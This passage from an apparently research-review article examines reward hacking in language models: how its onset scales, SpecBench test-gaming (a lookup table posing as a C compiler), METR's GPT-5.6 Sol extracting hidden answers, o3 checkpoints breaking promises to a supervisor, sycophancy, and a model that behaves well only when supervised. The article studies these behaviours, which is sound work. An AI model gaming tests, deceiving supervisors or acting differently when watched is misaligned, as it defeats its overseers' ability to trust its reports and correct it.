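A policy that hacks more often before training can take substantially longer to reach the onset, as Deng, Bie and Ponomareva found in one case. The same starting policy also reached the onset at very different steps when they changed the problem order, the learning rate or the number of outputs. These results agree with the simple model, in which the onset depends only logarithmically on the starting rate but is inversely proportional to the speed of reinforcement.

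A second loophole let code earn the full reward by passing only the examples shown in the prompt. Among the starting policy's outputs that did so, flawed algorithms were fairly common and hard-coded answers much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated. This may be because the policy can hard-code the examples for any problem, while a flawed algorithm passes them only by luck.

The researchers also used SimHack to choose the order of the training problems. They designed several orders by hand, selected the four that looked best in simulation and tested them in real runs. On average, these reached the onset 96.6% later than four baseline orders, which would move an onset at step 100 to about step 197. Almost half of the outputs can be hacks before the onset, although the abstract describes the result as training for longer "without hacking". The new orders delay hacking but leave the loophole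 open.

The improvement over a plain random order may be smaller than 96.6%, because one of the four baselines, easy problems first, reached the onset sooner than many of the other orders. Starting with easy problems leaves the hard ones until late in training, when honest solutions are scarce. Before the onset, the selected orders' accuracy without hacking was 4.7% higher in relative terms.

SimHack has been shown to work only when the planned run uses the same problems and loophole as the small runs, and it needs a detector that recognises the hacks. It can't predict a new kind of cheating. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours and one large run about 49, so the method saves computation only for about three or more recipes.

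### Evidence from larger models

In these experiments, researchers trained small models and left loopholes open on purpose. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) used environments from the company's own training. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva cite it among the studies in which reinforcement learning finds hacks that are rare at first and quickly makes them more frequent. According to Thaman, the model that learned to hack in Anthropic's coding environments also misbehaved more broadly in some evaluations, including by being deceptive about its goals and taking actions resembling sabotage.

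Thaman compared two older DeepSeek models, V3 and R1-Zero, which have the same architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. On identical tasks, V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero's rate was at least 11 percentage points higher in each of the four kinds of task.

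The comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning, because everything after the initial training differs. V3 may have learned from its example answers to follow instructions as people intend them, which R1-Zero never learned. R1-Zero also reasons at length before acting, which may help it find shortcuts. Comparing two finished models also doesn't show when in training the difference arose. Thaman calls the result strong evidence of an association but not a clean test of the cause.

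The smaller percentages also don't match the sample that the paper describes. With ten examples of each kind of task and six scored steps per example, a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%, but the rates listed for V3 are between 0.4% and 0.8%. Thaman may have used more runs than he describes, or an unstated weighting. The gap between the models is so large that this discrepancy is unlikely to change which one has the higher rate.

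Models trained with reinforcement learning don't always have high exploit rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose training combined reinforcement learning with other methods, used no exploits on the standard tasks and had exploit rates of 1.8% and 1.2% on the hard ones.

### Reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3 run

Comparing checkpoints from a single run avoids some of these confounds. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They measured how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader (any automated process that scores its outputs) rewards.

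The researchers changed those beliefs by fine-tuning two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as articles and memos. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader rewards one style of code and that users prefer another. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. If R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which the copies use the first style, the measure is

gap = log[ R₁/(1 − R₁) ] − log[ R₂/(1 − R₂) ].

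A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference more than the users'. The reversal is needed because a model that learned only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too.

The main experiment used three harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of coding tasks. It compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. In all three comparisons, the average gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first, with a probability that rounds to 1.000. The gaps for pairs without the grader changed much less.

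The trend is less certain for individual sets of tasks. It was clear on two of the four original sets, but on the other two the probability of an increase ranged from 0.171 to 1.000, depending on the comparison. Among the ten added sets, the probability exceeded 0.95 in 20 of 30 comparisons with the grader. These probabilities account only for the randomness in sampling outputs, not for differences that might appear if OpenAI repeated the run.

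Part of the increase could come from better recall, because the invented documents came up more often in the last checkpoint's reasoning. The gap still grew when Højmark and colleagues kept only outputs that recalled the documents correctly, but on the ten added sets this filter kept at most 1.1% of the first checkpoint's outputs.

In a separate test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but completing the task meant breaking the promise. The first checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents stated that the grader rewards completing the task, and 24% when they stated that it rewards honesty. For the last checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap in log-odds grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

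Reward-seeking is a disposition, and it is distinct from how often a model hacks. A reward-seeking model behaves honestly if it believes that the grader rewards honesty, while another model may special-case tests out of habit without representing a grader at all. But the two are related. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that Redwood Research had trained to exploit coding tests. In one test of coding style, the rate at which this model chose a style differed by an average of 86 percentage points depending on whether the grader or a rival preferred it, compared with 33 points for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, a model from another company, the same kind of training raised the difference from 2 points to 15. The o3 results don't show how often each checkpoint hacked, and four checkpoints are too few to distinguish a steady rise from an S-shaped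 one.

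## Whether more capable models exploit their rewards more

Pan and colleagues predicted in 2022 that reward hacking would become more common as models grew. The 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues takes this as given and sets out to explain why it "gets worse as models get smarter". That phrase runs together three claims:

- *Training.* A larger policy exploits a given flawed reward more than a smaller policy trained against the same reward.
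- *Frequency.* A more capable finished model cheats more often on a given set of tasks.
- *Reach.* A stronger model finds exploits that weaker models can't.

Any of these can be true without the others. A strong model might be capable of more exploits than a weak one and still use them less, because it can solve most tasks as intended or because its developers trained it not to exploit the reward.

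### Coding tasks with hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested finished models on 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines of code to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, and it can run the tests and revise its program many times. The agent cannot see a second set of tests.

Each visible test checks one feature, while the hidden tests combine several. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a hidden test might need all three in one query. The specification already requires these combinations, and a reference program for each task passes both sets. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

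gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

In about 2,000 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several cheaper or open models, nearly all the models ended up passing nearly all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, passed more of the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden pass rates was smaller, but no model closed it. Claude Opus 4.6, working in Anthropic's Claude Code, had gaps of 43 to 48 points under all three of the search methods that decided which version of a program to develop further.

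The gap also grew with the size of the task, by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code according to the paper's abstract and 27 according to the main text. That figure describes the 90th percentile of the runs rather than the average, and the fit is loose (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew.

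### Exploitation or inability

A weak agent that never tries to game the tests would also have a large gap. Suppose an agent gets every feature working on its own, and any two features work together with probability r. A hidden test that combines four features involves six pairs, so it passes with probability r⁶ if the pairs are independent. That is 94% for r = 0.99, 53% for r = 0.9 and 26% for r = 0.8. The gaps would be 6, 47 and 74 points without any exploitation, and they would shrink as models improved.

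Much of the evidence in *SpecBench* fits this reading. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found few deliberate exploits. The most common failure was a program whose features worked separately but didn't share the information they needed to work together. Weaker models produced more of these failures, which the researchers say aren't deliberate reward hacking.

They also added tests of combined features to the visible set, which should have closed the gap if the agents had only neglected what wasn't tested. This cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on one database task, although that task has only 11 hidden tests. On the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed, probably because the agents couldn't get the combinations to work.

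A gap between visible and hidden test scores can appear even when nobody has optimised against the visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler under human supervision, using a different test suite from SpecBench's. On SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It failed hidden tests mainly because it accepted invalid programs, and the suite used in its development contained only valid ones. One could call this overfitting to the development suite, but the compiler did not exploit SpecBench's visible tests.

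All these cases mislead a developer who trusts the visible tests. But the distinction matters for the claim about how often models cheat. The finding that stronger models have smaller gaps supports the claim that they write better programs more than the claim that they cheat less.

MMLU is also a coarse measure of capability, since it tests academic knowledge rather than programming. The agents differed in their coding tools as well as their models. GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 ran in their own makers' tools, while the others ran in an open-source one.

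An earlier study by the same team, reprinted as an appendix, compared three frontier models on two kinds of optimisation problem. A run counted as hacking if the visible score improved but the real one didn't. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate on GPU code (84.0%, compared with 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex) and the lowest on ten algorithm problems (33.3%, compared with 55.7%). The margins of error on the algorithm problems are wide, but the reversal casts doubt on whether each model has one general rate of hacking.

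### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

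The estimate depends heavily on how one counts such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Runs dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these estimates a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day. Both higher estimates are therefore far outside the range METR tested.

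METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. When METR dropped the cheating runs, it had no data left for several of the long tasks, which implies that Sol cheated in every attempt at those tasks. This is strong evidence that a frontier model can cheat often, particularly on long tasks.

METR's evaluation of Sol is weak evidence about scaling, because METR didn't compare Sol with smaller versions of the same model. Transformer places the 11.3-hour estimate for Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, so by that estimate Sol had the most detected cheating but wasn't the most capable model. But the comparison is partly circular, because the estimate counts runs in which Sol cheated as failures. If Sol could have solved those tasks honestly, the estimate understates its ability.

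METR also notes that prompts and task wording can affect cheating rates. It can count only the cheating it detects, and it would be more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to hide it.

### Sycophancy and model size

Testing the claim about training requires policies of different sizes and a fixed reward. Some of the older evidence for it concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published tests in which users describe their views before asking a question. They found that larger models agreed with the user more often, and that training from human feedback didn't remove the sycophancy.

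*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports three of these tests on Google's PaLM models. Agreement with the user increased by 19.8% from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 62-billion-parameter model, and by a further 10.0% from there to the 540-billion-parameter model.

Reward exploitation can't explain this increase, because PaLM was trained only to predict text, not to maximise a reward. A larger model may be better at predicting what someone with the stated views would say next.

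More recent measurements suggest that sycophancy has at least two origins. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models at different stages of training in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. Base models largely did not abandon an answer when the user objected, but every model with further training did. This second behaviour is a better candidate for reward exploitation, although the further training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences.

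### Larger policies under the same reward

In the 2022 scaling experiment, policies of two sizes reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence. Smaller policies overoptimised more under DPO, but in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model.

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, larger policies had smaller average gains on mathematics, programming and science benchmarks, whether the reward model had 32 or 200 billion parameters. This could be because larger policies exploit the reward model more, or because they start with higher scores and have less left to learn. Benchmark scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

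Mahmoud and colleagues measured exploitation more directly in their rubric experiments. They trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against the same weak judge, with the same prompts and settings. They then measured the share of criteria newly accepted by the weak judge that three stronger models all rejected. This share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at all three policy sizes.

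The larger policies nevertheless reached higher gold rewards. The gold reward peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy and at step 200 for the 14-billion-parameter one. The largest policy's gold reward was highest at the last checkpoint, step 400, and might also have declined in a longer run.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on small grid puzzles. In one puzzle, the agent can take a shortcut across a forbidden tile. The training reward penalises this only when a supervisor is present, while a hidden reward always penalises it. In two of three runs with 7 billion parameters, the training reward ended at about 25 and the hidden reward at about 10. With 14 billion, they ended at about 40 and 25. Çağatan and Zhao write that the gap narrows at the largest size, but these rounded figures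 give a gap of 15 points at both sizes.

The 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models probably behaved differently despite having the same gap. In the original 2017 puzzle, the penalty for crossing the tile is 30 points and a supervisor is present half the time. An agent that crosses the tile whenever it is unsupervised therefore has an average gap of 15 points, whatever it does under supervision. But it can't reach a training reward of 40, which is about the maximum, if it also incurs the penalty in every supervised attempt. The 14-billion model seems to have learned to avoid the tile when supervised and cross it otherwise, while the 7-billion model crossed it in both cases. The larger model earned more hidden reward, but apparently behaved well only under supervision. Its training had not fully converged, so this pattern might have changed with more training.

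Other experiments have not found a consistent effect of model size. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers models that process images as well as text. Under an exploitable reward, the hacking rate fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion with one training algorithm, DAPO, but the effect of size depended on the algorithm. In Wu and Tang's programming environment, where the policy can overwrite its tests, Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters hacked at nearly the same rate. The hacking rates of the two small models they trained from other families differed by 21 percentage points.

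*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) shows the clearest growth in hacking with model size. In its main environment, hacking appeared only above a certain size, at a rate of 0.48 with 7 billion parameters and 0.65 with 14 billion. A separate measure of how well the model understood its evaluator rose from 0.62 to 0.78.

| Study | Model sizes (parameters) | Held fixed | Result with larger models |
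|---|---|---|---|
| *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* | 8 to 540 billion | Test questions; no reward in training | Sycophancy rises |
| *Does RLHF Scale?* | 9 to 200 billion | Reward model and training method | Benchmark gain shrinks; exploitation not measured |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 7 to 32 billion | Judge, rubrics, prompts and settings | Exploitation rises equally in training; gold reward is higher |
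| Çağatan and Zhao | 1.5 to 14 billion | Rewards and settings | Gap persists; hidden reward improves in some puzzles |
| *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* | 2 to 8 billion | Exploitable reward and algorithm (DAPO) | Hacking falls from 67.2% to 45.5% |
| Wu and Tang | 4 and 8 billion | Environment and protocol | Hacking barely changes (79.0% and 75.2%) |
| *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* | Up to 14 billion | Environment | Hacking appears at 7 billion and rises |

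Reward exploitation clearly rose with model size in one of the five studies that measured it, fell in another, and changed little in the other three. The largest policy in these studies had 32 billion parameters, so extending either trend to frontier models would be speculative.

### Exploits that weaker models miss

The size threshold in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* supports the claim about reach, as do the sudden changes in strategy that Pan and colleagues saw in larger traffic agents.

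Some exploits also take considerable skill. On SpecBench's C compiler task, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" recognised each test and returned the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

An earlier version from the same run was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. The final result therefore reflects selection as well as the model's ability to invent the exploit.

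A model can fail to find an exploit that it is able to use. Llama 3.2 3B could cheat after Khalifa and colleagues taught it by example, but it hadn't discovered the method by itself. Small samples can also miss an exploit that a model knows. A model that cheats in 3% of its attempts has about a 5% chance of showing no cheating in 100 attempts, but reinforcement learning over many thousands of attempts would almost certainly find and reinforce the exploit.

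### What else changes with capability

Frontier models differ from weaker ones in training as well as size. Thaman's comparison of two equally large DeepSeek models suggests that reinforcement learning may matter more than size. Training data matters too. After training on the puzzle, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B showed reward hacking in 41% of cases on a separate programming benchmark, compared with 17% for Qwen3-8B. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that coding-specialised and larger models are more vulnerable, but models with 7 and 8 billion parameters are too close in size to tell us much about its effect.

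Better instruction-following can reduce apparent hacking, because a model may miss the goal without trying to exploit anything. Çağatan and Zhao tested finished models on a boat race without telling them to complete laps. Qwen3-235B-Instruct earned a hidden reward of −9, and 22 when told the goal. A version of the same size trained to reason at length earned 48 without being told. In Thaman's comparison, by contrast, the model trained by reinforcement learning alone cheated more.

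Task difficulty complicates comparisons over time. A stronger model has less need to cheat on a fixed set of tasks, but developers tend to give stronger models harder work. Thaman found that models cheat more on harder versions of a task, so cheating could become rarer on every fixed benchmark while staying just as common in everyday use.

In the simple model behind the S-shaped rise of cheating, greater capability can either delay hacking or hasten it. With the same invented update strength as before (η = 0.1), a small policy that starts by cheating 0.1% of the time and solves 20% of problems honestly reaches the onset at step 86. A larger policy that starts with the same rate of cheating but solves 60% of problems honestly reaches it at step 173. If the larger policy is also better at finding the loophole and starts by cheating 10% of the time, it reaches the onset at step 55. The effect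 depends on whether capability raises the starting rate of cheating or the rate of honest solutions more, so an experiment on model size needs to measure both before training begins.
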